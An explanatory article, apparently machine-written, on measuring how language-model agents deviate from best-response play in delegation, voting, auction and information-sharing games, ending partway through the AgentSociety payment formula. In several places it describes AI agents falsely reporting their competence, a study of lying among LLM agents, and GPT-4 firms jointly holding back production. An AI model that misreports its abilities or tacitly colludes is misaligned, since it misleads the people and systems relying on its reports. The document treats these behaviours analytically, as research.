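# How language-model agents depart from best-response play when they delegate tasks and share information

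## Delegation games, information-sharing games and best responses

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model reads a description of its situation and chooses what to do next. Developers often run several such agents together, and each must decide whether to do a task itself or pass it to a more capable agent, and how much of what it knows to tell the others. Some designers use payments to guide both decisions. An agent earns money or points when the agent to which it passed a task succeeds, and it may earn more later by sharing the right information now. The mathematical guarantees for these schemes assume that every agent plays a *best response*, meaning the strategy that earns it the highest expected payoff, given how the others play. A programmer can write that strategy into a conventional program, but a language model may or may not play it.

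### Mechanisms, strategies and equilibria

The terms in this section come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions in which each participant's outcome depends on the others' choices. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes any system of interacting agents by its players, their strategies, their payoffs and their information. A strategy is a full plan, not a single move. An example is "Pass the task on if the other agent reports a success rate above 0.4, otherwise keep it." A plan that chooses between actions at random, with fixed probabilities, is called a mixed strategy.

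Private information is anything that only one participant knows. The most important kind here is an agent's competence, its true probability of success at a task. Language-model agents have plenty of private information even when nobody intends it. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that each agent works from its own context window (the limited text a model can take in at once), that a supervising agent can learn little from another model's internal parameters, and that the supervisor usually cannot see the reasoning behind an answer.

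A mechanism is the set of rules that determines what each participant in an interaction may do, learns and receives. Rauba and colleagues split it into a decision rule, which determines the outcome, and a transfer rule, which determines payments. A participant's payoff is the value it places on the outcome, plus any payment it receives or minus any it makes. In their example, the owner of a gold mine cannot see whether the miner works hard. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one third to two thirds, and a poor result brings in $500. On a fixed wage, the miner shirks because extra effort is a burden that earns him nothing, and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for a find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433, even though the owner still cannot see the effort.

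*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) describes two self-driving cars that each choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a beach road, worth 2. Congestion takes 3 off each car's payoff if both choose the motorway and 2 if both choose the beach road. If the other car takes the motorway, a car gets 3 by joining it and 2 by taking the beach road. If the other car takes the beach road, a car gets 6 on the motorway and 0 on the beach road. The motorway is therefore a best response whatever the other car does, which makes it a *dominant strategy*. If both cars take it, their choices form a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. John Nash defined the concept in 1950 and proved that every finite game has such an equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies.

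Most games have no dominant strategies, which limits what the designer of a mechanism can guarantee. A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if the behaviour its designer wants is a best response. In the strong form, that behaviour is a dominant strategy, so a participant need not think about the others. The weaker form requires only that it be a best response when everyone else also behaves as the designer wants. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) uses an equilibrium of this weaker kind, which it calls truthful and obedient, in which agents report their private information honestly and then carry out the plans the mechanism recommends. If one agent does neither, the best responses of the others can change.

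Incentive compatibility is also a property of the rules, and it does not guarantee that participants will recognize what is in their interest. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) reviews laboratory experiments on mechanisms that assign people to schools or jobs. In some of these mechanisms, ranking one's preferences honestly is a dominant strategy, but human participants still misreported theirs. Some did not see that honesty was safe, some distrusted the mechanism, and some found the rules too complicated.

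### Why delegation depends on disclosure

In a delegation game the choice is who acts. Each participant keeps a task, or its vote on who performs the task, or hands it to another. In an information-sharing game the choice is what to tell, and the payoff comes entirely from what others do once they have heard it. (Sourbut and colleagues use "delegation game" for something else, people handing decisions to machines that then meet one another. Here it means agents handing tasks or votes among themselves.)

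A delegation game does not need an information-sharing game if participants already know one another's competence. *On Rational Delegations in Liquid Democracy* (Bloembergen, Grossi and Lackner, 2018) introduced a delegation game for voters who may pass their votes along a chain of proxies, and its theorems assume that every voter knows how accurate every other voter is. Without that assumption, participants can delegate sensibly only by relying on what others tell them. In *AgentSociety* (Kesari and Kesari, 2026), a mechanism that rewards agents for both delegating and sharing information, competence is private, and an agent's only direct evidence of its neighbours' competence is what they disclose. The theorem that an agent benefits from delegating to a more competent neighbour therefore compares the agent's own competence with the competence its neighbour has *disclosed*.

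In a two-agent example, agent A's best response depends on agent B's true competence. The agents vote on who performs a task, and success pays the performer 10. A succeeds with probability 0.6, but has only a 0.2 chance of getting the task if it keeps its vote. If A delegates to B, B gets the task for certain, and A earns 3 when B succeeds. A's expected payoff is therefore 0.2 × 0.6 × 10 = 1.2 if it keeps its vote and 3 times B's true competence if it delegates. B reports a competence of 0.8.

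| B's true competence | A keeps its vote | A delegates to B | A's best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | keep |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | either |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | delegate |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 | delegate |

A breaks even by delegating if B's competence is 0.4. If B's report is true, delegating doubles A's expected payoff, but if B's competence is really 0.3, A loses a quarter of it. A's own situation is the same in both cases, so its best response depends on how likely the report is to be true. Suppose A considers only these two possibilities and gives the report a probability *r* of being true. Its expected payoff from delegating is then 3 × (0.8*r* + 0.3(1 − *r*)), or 0.9 + 1.5*r*. This exceeds the 1.2 A expects without delegating when *r* is above 0.2, so delegating can be the best response even if A thinks the report is probably false.

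The value of *r* should depend on B's incentives, which the example has so far left out. If B earns something whenever it succeeds and faces no penalty for a false report, a B with competence 0.3 also has reason to report 0.8. Both kinds of B then send the same message, so A learns nothing from it and has to rely on what it knew beforehand. Economists call messages that are free to send and can't be verified cheap talk. If one B in ten is able, *r* is 0.1, delegating is worth 1.05, and A should keep its vote. If half of them are able, delegating is worth 1.65.

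This pattern of reports, beliefs and choices is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each participant plays a best response given its beliefs about what it cannot see, and those beliefs follow by the rules of probability from what it has observed and the others' strategies. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) uses an equilibrium of this type as the benchmark for when language models bargaining over supply contracts settle and how they divide the gains. For agents that meet repeatedly, Kesari and Kesari use a *partially observable stochastic game*, in which everyone's actions together change the state of the world from step to step, while each participant sees only part of that state and collects its own payoff.

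### What changes when the participant is a language model

A rule-based participant follows a fixed, written strategy. For agent A, a program of a few lines would estimate B's competence, multiply it by 3, compare the result with 1.2 and choose the larger. Anyone can read the program and work out how it will respond to any report. Replacing this program with a language model leaves the mechanism unchanged but changes three things about the participant.

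A language-model agent gets its objective from a prompt. The instructions in Kesari and Kesari's experiments include, in capitals, the sentence "YOU ARE A UTILITY MAXIMISER", and the goal in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) is a single line telling the agent to maximise its own units of experimental money. Such a line is text that the model takes into account, along with the rest of the prompt and any tendencies left by training, rather than a function that the software maximises. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) examines the reasoning that such agents write out and models their play as if each maximised a sum of its own payoff, its estimates of the others' payoffs, and a penalty for straying far from what the others do. If that is a fair description, an agent can respond well to a game slightly different from the one its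 designer wrote down. When an agent acts for somebody, its objective may also differ from its principal's, a gap that *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) singles out as new to mechanism design.

A language-model agent's choices are also sampled. The model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, and the surrounding software draws one. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is; at zero, the software always takes the most likely continuation. Kesari and Kesari ran five of their six models at zero and the sixth, GPT-5-mini, at 1, the only value it accepts. A mixed strategy also involves random choice, but it is a best response only when the options it mixes are equally good. In the example, with an honest B, an agent that keeps its vote one time in ten averages 2.28 instead of 2.4, with no strategic benefit to offset the loss.

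A language model may compute the payoffs, or it may rely on a rule such as "B is more capable, so delegate". This rule gives the right choice when B honestly reports 0.8, but it gives the same choice when keeping the vote has the higher payoff. For example, if the reward for success rises from 10 to 30 and A's share of B's success stays at 3, keeping the vote is worth 3.6 and delegating is worth 2.4, but the rule still leads A to delegate. A single action that matches the best response is therefore weak evidence that an agent best-responds. The evidence gets stronger as the agent keeps matching while the numbers change.

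*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) searched simulated populations of rule-based agents, with varying aggressiveness, risk aversion and opportunism, for those that behaved most like groups of language-model agents in a resource game. The best matches reproduced some group totals, such as resources over time and the rate of attacks. They did not necessarily reproduce how the language models' behaviour shifted when the experimenters changed the prompt, for instance by adding information about neighbours or a memory of reputations. A designer who treats language models as fixed rules would miss this sensitivity to the prompt.

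A language model can have an advantage over a program written to accept every report. The program will delegate to a dishonest B for as long as it runs, whereas a language model that can see its past payments could use them to detect the dishonesty.

### Equilibrium play, best response and the good of the group

Calling an agent rational can mean that it plays its equilibrium strategy, that it best-responds to what the others actually do, or that the result is good for the group. An agent can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

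If the mechanism in the example of A and B fines false reports heavily enough to make honesty B's best response, then in equilibrium B tells the truth and A delegates whenever the report is above 0.4. But a language model in B's place might have a competence of 0.3 and report 0.8 despite the fine. If A follows its equilibrium strategy and delegates, its expected payoff is 0.9. If A has learned to discount B's reports and keeps its vote, it departs from the equilibrium, but its expected payoff is 1.2. Scoring A against the equilibrium would therefore count keeping the vote as a mistake, even though it is a better response to B's actual conduct than delegating.

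Comparing an agent's play with its equilibrium strategy and with a best response gives the same verdict when everyone else plays their equilibrium strategies, because an equilibrium strategy is by definition a best response to those strategies. Kesari and Kesari approximate this condition by placing one language model at a time among programs that follow a written best-response rule, so any departure comes from the model under test. Such an experiment shows little about a system made up entirely of language models, where each agent's best response depends on the others' errors.

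A game may also have several equilibria, or none. In the voting game of Bloembergen and colleagues, suppose two voters are each right with probability 0.8 and each lose 0.1 in effort by voting in person. Voting is then worth 0.7, and delegating to someone who votes is worth 0.8. If they delegate to each other, neither votes and each gets 0.5, the same as from a coin toss. The game has two equilibria in pure strategies (those that involve no randomising), one for each choice of who votes, and the theory does not predict which will occur. When Bloembergen and colleagues simulated 250 voters who all chose once, simultaneously, and knew their neighbours' accuracy, up to half ended up in such delegation circles. *Power in Liquid Democracy* (2020) shows that if voters also want influence for its own sake, some delegation games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. Participants may also fail to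 reach an equilibrium by adjusting to one another over time. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that no adjustment process that meets a few minimal conditions finds an equilibrium in every game.

A group can do poorly even when every agent best-responds. The two cars both follow a dominant strategy and average 3 each, but they would average 4 with one on each road. A car that moved to the beach road would lose 1 and the other would gain 3, so here a failure to best-respond would improve the total. Bloembergen and colleagues describe a similar problem with delegation. One voter is barely better than a coin toss, for example right 52 per cent of the time, and votes without effort, while all the others would be right every time but at an effort of 0.49. Voting in person is worth 0.51 to an expert and delegating to the weak voter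 is worth 0.52, so every expert delegates and the group is right 52 per cent of the time. If one expert had voted, the other experts could have delegated to that expert, and nearly everyone would have been right. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the gap between the group's outcome and the best possible one can be almost arbitrarily large, even when a game has a single equilibrium and every agent is perfectly capable and perfectly loyal to its principal.

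They also prove that in some games exact best responses give everyone the highest possible payoff, while responses that fall short by an arbitrarily small margin can leave the group close to the worst result. Many games are less sensitive to small shortfalls. In two voting experiments by Campbell and colleagues, which *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) summarises, human participants delegated two to three times as often as the equilibrium predicted, and the groups did worse than they would have done by simple majority vote.

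## Measuring how far an agent is from best response

An agent's *decision-level divergence* is the gap between its action and the best response in a given situation. Its *trajectory-level divergence* is the gap between its whole run of play and the run that best-response play would have produced. The two can differ sharply, because one early mistake may lower all of the agent's later payoffs.

### Agreement, regret and tolerance

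The simplest decision-level measure is the agreement rate, the share of decisions in which the agent picks a best response. Every mistake lowers it by the same amount, however much payoff the agent loses. Suppose B's true competence is 0.41 and A knows it. Delegating is worth 1.23 and keeping the vote is worth 1.2, so A loses 0.03 by keeping it. If B's competence is 0.8, A loses 1.2 by keeping the vote, forty times as much.

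Regret captures the difference. The regret of taking action a in situation s is

regret(s, a) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

Here Q\*(s, a) is the expected payoff from taking action a now and playing best responses from then on, and V\*(s) is the highest Q\* among the available actions. If several actions are optimal, all of them have zero regret. Since both terms are expected payoffs, a bad choice that happens to turn out well still has positive regret.

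Regret is measured in units of payoff, so a few high-stakes situations can dominate an average. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, corrected for this by dividing the regret of each action by the difference in payoff between the best and worst actions available. They gave seven models 324 scenarios, each with three successive decisions about whether to rely on, check or help an unreliable partner. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose an optimal action 93.2 per cent of the time and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 90.1 per cent, but DeepSeek's mistakes were smaller on average, so its average normalised regret was 1.19 per cent compared with Gemini's 3.72 per cent. The ranking by regret is also better supported, because the two models' confidence intervals overlap for the rate of optimal choices but not for regret.

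A compromise is to measure the share of decisions whose regret is at most some tolerance ε, as research on data markets does with a measure called Pass@ε. With a tolerance of 0.05, keeping the vote is acceptable when B's competence is 0.41 but a mistake when it is 0.8. The tolerance should reflect the stakes of the game. A larger tolerance raises the score of an agent that chooses at random, so the experimenter has to recompute the random baseline whenever the tolerance changes.

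Agreement can also mislead when many actions are equally good. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. The strongest bidder valued the item at 90 and its nearest rival at 65. Llama 3.1 8B's bids ranged from 75 to 100 and equalled 90 in only one of 30 trials, while Llama 4 Scout bid 90 every time. Both models won every trial. If the rival bids 65, any higher bid wins at a price of 65, so all of Llama 3.1's bids were best responses. Its agreement rate is 3.3 per cent if only the truthful bid counts as correct, but 100 per cent if every best response does.

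The low score is still useful because Llama 3.1's bids, though they cost it nothing against this rival, would have failed against others. A bid of 100 would have lost money against a rival that bid 95, and a bid of 75 would have missed a profitable purchase against a rival that bid 80.

### Best response to what?

An experimenter who computes regret must assume something about how the other participants play. Take again the case in which B's equilibrium strategy is to report its competence honestly. B's competence is 0.3, but it reports 0.8, and A keeps its vote. When asked, A assigns a probability of one half to B's competence being 0.8 and one half to its being 0.3.

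| Reference | Keeping is worth | Delegating is worth | Regret of keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's equilibrium play | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| B's actual play | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A's stated belief | 1.2 | 1.65 | 0.45 |

Measuring against equilibrium play detects departures from what the mechanism's designer predicted, while measuring against actual play detects payoff lost against the participants the agent really faced. Measuring against A's stated belief detects a failure to act on what A reports thinking. In this case A made the more profitable choice, but that choice contradicted its stated belief, so the good result may have been luck.

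The choice of reference matters in experiments too. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), language models ran firms that chose how much to produce. The models produced close to the Nash equilibrium quantity when they competed against a program that played the equilibrium or a best response. When two GPT-4 agents competed, they often produced at most half the equilibrium quantity, which raised prices and profits for both. In a single round, a firm's best response to a rival that cuts production is usually to produce more, so both agents seem to be making a mistake. Over many rounds, holding back can be a best response to a rival that would retaliate, so a one-round measure cannot distinguish a mistake from a best response in the repeated game.

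An agent can also play the best response while holding a wrong belief about its opponent. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes a model that correctly identified a randomly moving opponent only 26 per cent of the time but still played near-optimally, with a score of 0.87. Constant defection was the best response, and the model already favoured defection when unsure. The same habit would lower its payoff against an opponent that rewards cooperation.

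Conversely, an agent may have a good belief about its opponent but fail to act on it. Sobotka, Karabağ and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, used three models' internal activity to estimate what they believed about their opponents. In about 95 per cent of games, a best response to that belief would have earned more than the model did. For Llama 3.1 70B, this response would have achieved 96.2 per cent of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent's strategy, so most of the loss came from failing to act on the belief.

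*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives a formula for separating the two sources of loss. If A keeps its vote while giving B's report a probability of one half, it loses 1.2 compared with the best action when the report is true and nothing when it is false, so its expected loss is 0.6. Of this, 0.45 comes from failing to choose the better action given its belief. The other 0.15 comes from not knowing B's competence, and A would lose that much even if it delegated. Information about B would save A the 0.15 only if A acted on it. If A kept its vote regardless of what it learned, it would still lose 0.6 on average.

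Models often state their beliefs in words such as "probably", so these beliefs need careful scoring. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a judge converts such phrases into probabilities, and the scoring program accepts any action that maximises expected payoff under those probabilities. The score therefore depends partly on how the judge interprets the phrases.

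### Scoring every decision in five small games

*Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) applied several of these measures to every decision in five games where players lack some information about the opponent's position: two simple forms of poker (Kuhn and Leduc), the bidding game Goofspiel, Liar's Dice and the board game Dark Hex. The models, Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Mistral-Nemo (12B), were small by 2026 standards, and none was a reasoning model. They played four opponents at temperature zero, without memory of earlier hands, and made about 1.19 million decisions in the main runs. The CFR+ algorithm computed a close approximation to an equilibrium for each game.

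At each decision, the researchers asked the model for an action and then, in a separate call that did not include the action, for its belief about what the opponent was hiding. They compared this belief with the one implied by the rules of probability if the opponent played the CFR+ equilibrium. They measured the difference as *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If an agent thinks two cards are equally likely when the correct probabilities are 75 and 25 per cent, the distance is 0.25.

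The models' average distances were 0.25 for Qwen, 0.28 for OLMo and 0.29 for Mistral. A player that stated the correct probabilities at its first decision and never updated them would have done better, at 0.17 to 0.18. The comparison somewhat favors that player because at many decisions the opponent had not yet done anything to learn from. Where the opponent had acted, the models' distances rose to between 0.42 and 0.43, about the same as that player's.

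Kingston and colleagues then tested whether each action was a best response to the belief the model had stated. The rates of agreement need to be compared with chance, which differs between the games because they offer different numbers of actions. Qwen's actions agreed with its beliefs 63 per cent of the time in Kuhn poker, where there are only two actions and random play would have scored 50 per cent. In Liar's Dice, where there can be twelve actions, the rate was 44 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for random play. The Liar's Dice result is therefore stronger evidence that Qwen's actions followed its beliefs, even though the rate is lower. OLMo's overall rate of 35 per cent was no better than chance.

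Near-ties in payoff explain little of the models' departure from best response. When the researchers also counted actions within 0.01 of the best payoff as matches, Mistral's agreement in Liar's Dice rose from 18 to 43 per cent, but the chance level doubled from 11 to 22 per cent. Across all games, Qwen's margin over chance fell slightly, Mistral's rose slightly and OLMo's stayed just below zero.

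The study also measured how far the models' play was from the equilibrium strategy, a distance that is easy to misread as lost payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. A player that always chooses rock is at a distance of two thirds from this strategy but has zero regret against an opponent that follows it, since every move has the same expected payoff. An opponent that noticed the pattern could win every round by playing paper. In Leduc poker, 87 per cent of the models' actions had a value within 0.01 of the best action's under the reference strategy, so large distances there often meant little lost payoff. In Goofspiel, the share was only 51 per cent.

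An agent that ignores its situation can also match a best response by accident. The researchers checked 38 combinations of model, game and opponent in which the reference strategy changed its action with the situation, and in 10 of them the model's action never changed. They withheld 57 of 180 belief scores, mostly because a model had seen too little variety or had repeated one action and one belief throughout.

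The belief scores are hard to interpret for two reasons. The belief prompt described an opponent that could not be exploited, whereas the action prompt did not describe the opponent, so some mismatches between beliefs and actions may come from the wording. The reference was also a single equilibrium, so a model that correctly recognised and exploited the opponent that always bet would have scored lower for doing so.

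### Measuring a whole run

The most direct measure over a whole run is the payoff shortfall, which is a best-responding agent's expected payoff minus this agent's expected payoff. The calculation holds the other agents' strategies fixed, but their moves can still change because a strategy may include reactions, such as refusing to deal with an agent that once kept its vote.

Under that condition, an exact identity links the shortfall to individual decisions. If π is the agent's strategy, π\* a best response and J the expected total payoff, then

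J(π\*) − J(π) = E[ Σₜ ( V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

The sum runs over rounds, and the expectation E is over the states the agent reaches when it plays π. A state here includes everything the agent knows and the number of rounds left. The formula is the performance difference lemma, which *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) credits to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002). *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (2019) states it in this form, with costs in place of payoffs.

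The proof uses the fact that Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) equals the expected payoff in round t plus the expected value of V\* in the next state. Each term of the sum is therefore the value available before the round, minus the round's payoff, minus the value available after it. When the terms are added, the value left after one round cancels against the value at the start of the next. This leaves the value at the start of the run, which is what a best-responding agent would earn, minus the agent's actual payoffs.

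Suppose A and B are due to meet for ten rounds, and B honestly reports a competence of 0.8. A wrongly keeps its vote in round one, and B never deals with A again. From round two on, keeping its vote is A's only option, so it is also the correct one.

| | Round 1 | Rounds 2–10 | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A matches the best response | no | yes | 9 of 10 |
| A's expected payoff | 1.2 | 10.8 | 12 |
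| Payoff if A always delegates | 2.4 | 21.6 | 24 |
| Regret counting one round only | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Regret counting the future | 12 | 0 | 12 |

A's agreement rate is 90 per cent, but it earns half of what it could have. Regret that counts only the current round also misses most of this shortfall. Regret that counts the future is 24 − 12 = 12 in round one and zero afterwards, so it sums to the full shortfall, as the identity requires.

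An error rate can also understate the loss if the experimenter measures it only along the best-response path, which here means while B is still willing to deal. Suppose A errs in 1 per cent of those rounds. Multiplying that rate by ten rounds and a loss of 1.2 per error gives a predicted total loss of 0.12. But after the first error, A loses 1.2 in that round and in every later one, so the true expected loss is 0.64. Over 100 rounds, the prediction rises tenfold to 1.2, while the true expected loss rises about seventyfold, to about 44.7.

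A general version of this result comes from research on programs that learn by copying an expert. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) reports a bound due to Ross and Bagnell. If the error rate is ε and the run lasts H rounds, each worth at most 1, the shortfall is at most of order εH² and never exceeds H. When ε is small, the first error is about equally likely to fall in any round, so on average half the run remains to be lost. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) therefore proposes a training method that aims for good performance in the situations a program's own actions lead to. An experimenter has the same reason to test an agent in those situations.

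The quadratic bound describes the worst case. If B forgave A after each lapse, A would lose exactly the 1.2 that the simple calculation predicts for a 1 per cent error rate over 100 rounds. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) applies the identity to tasks in which the agent can recover from any mistake in one step. No single action in these tasks can reduce the payoff by more than 1, so the shortfall cannot exceed the expected number of mistakes and grows at most linearly with the length of the run.

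Experimenters have observed such path dependence in language models. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) measures the loss from irreversible mistakes exactly. In the paper's puzzles, an agent may read records and then travel back in time once to change an event. Whatever it has read stays true, so reading the wrong record can rule out the change it needs. In one puzzle, looking at a photograph first lowers the chance of success from 100 to 30 per cent. Reading does not reduce the immediate payoff, so a measure limited to that payoff would show no regret.

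Zhang measured regret by adding up V\* minus Q\* over every step. In the 30 puzzles with this kind of trap, Claude Haiku 5.5 read the trap record in 28 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Luna in 39 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 56 per cent. Reading the trap record accounted for at least 97 per cent of each model's regret. Sonnet solved 67 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 91 per cent for optimal play. When a trap record had blocked the change Sonnet needed, it still tried to make the change in 39 per cent of cases. This added no regret because no plan could succeed by then, so all plans had equal value. DeepSeek Flash read the trap record in only 4 per cent of runs and stayed close to optimal play.

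### Comparing paths and populations

A designer may care about how events unfold as well as the payoffs, for instance whether agents use up a shared resource early or late. One can compare the state in each round with the state that best-response play would have produced, and average the differences. If the state in the ten-round example records only whether B will deal with A, the two runs differ in nine rounds, a distance of 0.9. A large distance doesn't necessarily mean a worse result, because if a third agent, C, were as able as B and A always delegated to C, the record of who performed the task would differ in every round without lowering A's payoff. Chance also makes runs differ, so both runs should use the same random draws where possible.

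Comparing language models with simulated rule-based populations does not require a best response. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, 20 agents running on GPT-5-mini managed industry, green industry and military forces for up to 40 rounds. They all drew on a shared biosphere, and everyone lost if it ran out. In the rule-based version, seven numbers determined how an agent used its industry, and three determined when and whom it attacked. All agents in a run had the same ten numbers, which the researchers chose at random.

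For every pair of a language-model run and a rule-based run, the researchers computed the average percentage error across the four resources over time, and the difference in attacks per agent per round. They combined the two as

distance = √(percentage error² + attack difference²)

and kept the closest 1 per cent of rule-based runs. For the largest initial biosphere, these runs clustered around particular levels of aggressiveness, risk aversion and opportunism, which gives a compact description of how the language-model groups behaved. It could still miss the models' sensitivity to the prompt, which was considerable. In the exploratory runs, telling agents what their neighbours owned almost tripled the number of attacks and raised the share of the biosphere left at the end from 3.5 to 22.6 per cent.

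There is always a closest 1 per cent, however poor the fit, so the size of the remaining error matters as much as the cluster. The two errors are also in different units, so adding their squares weights them arbitrarily. Most importantly, the researchers chose the rules at random, not for their payoffs, so a language-model population can closely resemble a rule-based one while both are far from best response.

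### Noise, wording and games too large to solve

Since a language model's choices are sampled, a single run is weak evidence of its strategy. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports the share of optimal moves in tic-tac-toe and Nim over 100 games per model, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for each share. Even though GPT-5.6 Sol chose optimally in all 36 of Chu and Huang's paired tests, the confidence interval for its share of optimal choices extends down to 90.4 per cent.

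Decisions from one run are not independent, so treating each as a separate observation makes results look more certain than they are. Zhang calculated intervals by resampling whole puzzles, and gave every model the same hidden facts in corresponding runs so that differences in luck would not affect the comparison. Setting the temperature to zero does not solve this problem. In the study by Kingston and colleagues, repeated runs at temperature zero differed only in the cards and other chance events, and the intervals did not cover uncertainty about the models themselves. At a temperature of 0.2, the number of combinations in which a model's action never varied fell from 16 to 5, while the belief scores barely changed.

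Wording can affect results as much as sampling does. Reversing the order of the listed options changed between 19 and 27 per cent of the decisions that Kingston and colleagues compared. In Zhang's puzzles, adding a one-sentence reminder that reading can make some changes impossible removed between a third and a half of the trap readings by Haiku, Luna and Sonnet. A measured divergence therefore depends on the prompt and settings as well as the model, so an experimenter should repeat the test with several wordings and report the spread.

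Errors in reading a model's output can be mistaken for errors in the model's judgement. Albayaydh and Zhao first recorded a 70 per cent success rate for Llama 3.1 8B in unstructured bargaining. A new run with corrected software gave 90 per cent. They then read the three remaining failures and found that two were agreements in an unexpected format, which raises the rate to about 97 per cent.

Many realistic games are too large for anyone to compute a best response. An experimenter can still check whether an agent's choices fit the payoffs stated in its prompt, or replace the agent with another strategy and compare the results. In *CEO Arena* (2026), eight language models ran competing companies for 500 simulated days, and the experimenters replaced each model in turn with a fixed rule found in a separate search. If the rule earns more than the model did in the same position against the same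 strategies, the difference is a minimum estimate of the model's shortfall, because a best response would earn at least as much as the rule. If the rule earns less, the shortfall remains unknown, because the search may have missed a better strategy.

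## AgentSociety, a mechanism that pays agents to delegate and to share information

In AgentSociety, the mechanism that Kesari and Kesari published in May 2026, agents vote on who performs a task instead of having a central planner assign it. An agent can earn money by passing its vote to a more competent neighbour. It attracts votes by telling its neighbours about its own competence or that of an agent it can reach.

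### Liquid democracy and diffusion auctions

The voting rules come from liquid democracy, in which voters may pass their votes along a chain of proxies. In *Liquid Democracy* (2021), Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia studied whether this helps a group answer a question with one right answer. In their example, many voters are each right two thirds of the time, and all of them know one voter who is right four fifths of the time. If everyone votes, the majority is almost certain to be right, because independent errors tend to cancel out. If everyone delegates to the best voter, the group is right only four fifths of the time. Kahng and colleagues proved that when voters decide based only on their own neighbourhood, no delegation rule can both beat direct voting in some large groups and avoid lasting harm in all the others. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (2021) later gave conditions under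 which delegation does no harm, chiefly that no voter collects too large a share of the votes.

AgentSociety uses votes to select the agent that does the work, not to pool independent opinions, so the chance of success equals that agent's competence. In the example, sending every vote to the best agent raises the chance of success from two thirds to four fifths. However, the most competent agent can lose the vote, for instance if it has few connections.

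AgentSociety's payments come from diffusion auctions, which reward buyers for telling others about a sale. A seller with one item can reach only its own neighbours in a network, and without a reward those neighbours have no reason to tell rival buyers. An older payment rule, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, rewards them but can make the seller lose money. If the only interested buyer values the item at 1 and stands at the end of a line, every intermediary receives 1 and the buyer pays nothing. *Mechanism Design in Social Networks* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2017) proposed a cheaper reward, based on how much an intermediary's invitations raise the price. In the paper's worked example, the winner pays 11, the highest bid from buyers who could hear of the sale without the winner. The highest bid from buyers who could hear of it without a particular intermediary was 10, so that intermediary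 receives 1 and the seller keeps 10.

Li and colleagues proved that each buyer's dominant strategy under this rule is to bid its true value and tell all its neighbours. *Probabilistic Mechanism Design in Diffusion Auctions* (2026) keeps the same requirement for auctions that choose the winner partly at random, with expected payoffs instead of certain ones. AgentSociety also pays the intermediaries on whom the result depended, but in equilibrium its agents disclose as little as they can, because their messages contain a competence figure and a higher figure can lower the sender's pay. An auction invitation contains only news of the sale, and passing it to more people never lowers the sender's reward.

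### One round of play

Agents with the same skills form a community within a larger network. An agent can give its vote only to a neighbour in its own community, but it can disclose information to any neighbour. It sees its own competence, its past payments and its neighbours' disclosures.

A round begins when a user's request reaches every agent. A splitting agent divides the request into an ordered list of tasks, such as finding a flight and then booking it. Each agent that can do a task sends its reported competence, its vote (which it keeps or gives to a neighbour) and a list of its neighbours to a program called the ledger. All agents know the ledger's rules.

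An agent that keeps its vote is a *guru*. If D(g) is the set of agents whose votes reach guru g, directly or through others, its vote count is

V(g) = |D(g)| + 1

where the extra one is the guru's own vote. For a request with a single task, the guru with the most votes does the work.

If there are several tasks, the ledger joins gurus into a path. At each step, it picks a representative for the current guru, the supporter that reports the highest total competence on the tasks still to come. If the representative has declared a link to an agent able to do the next task, the path continues to the guru that holds that agent's vote, and the ledger adds the new guru's votes to the path's total. Otherwise the path ends there, even if another supporter has such a link. For example, if the first guru has four votes and the representative's link leads to a guru with three, the path has seven. The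 ledger repeats this process until the last task and then chooses the complete path with the most votes.

Only *critical* agents on the winning path receive payment. To identify them, the ledger works out what would have happened if each agent on the path had kept its vote. An agent is critical if the winning path would still have included it, which for a single task means that it had enough votes behind it to win by itself. Kesari and Kesari prove that the critical agents for a task form an unbroken chain in which each votes for the next, ending at the guru. If c′ᵢ is the competence that the i-th agent in this chain reports, its payoff is

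pᵢ = Iᵢ × ( f(c′ᵢ) − f(c′ᵢ₋₁) )

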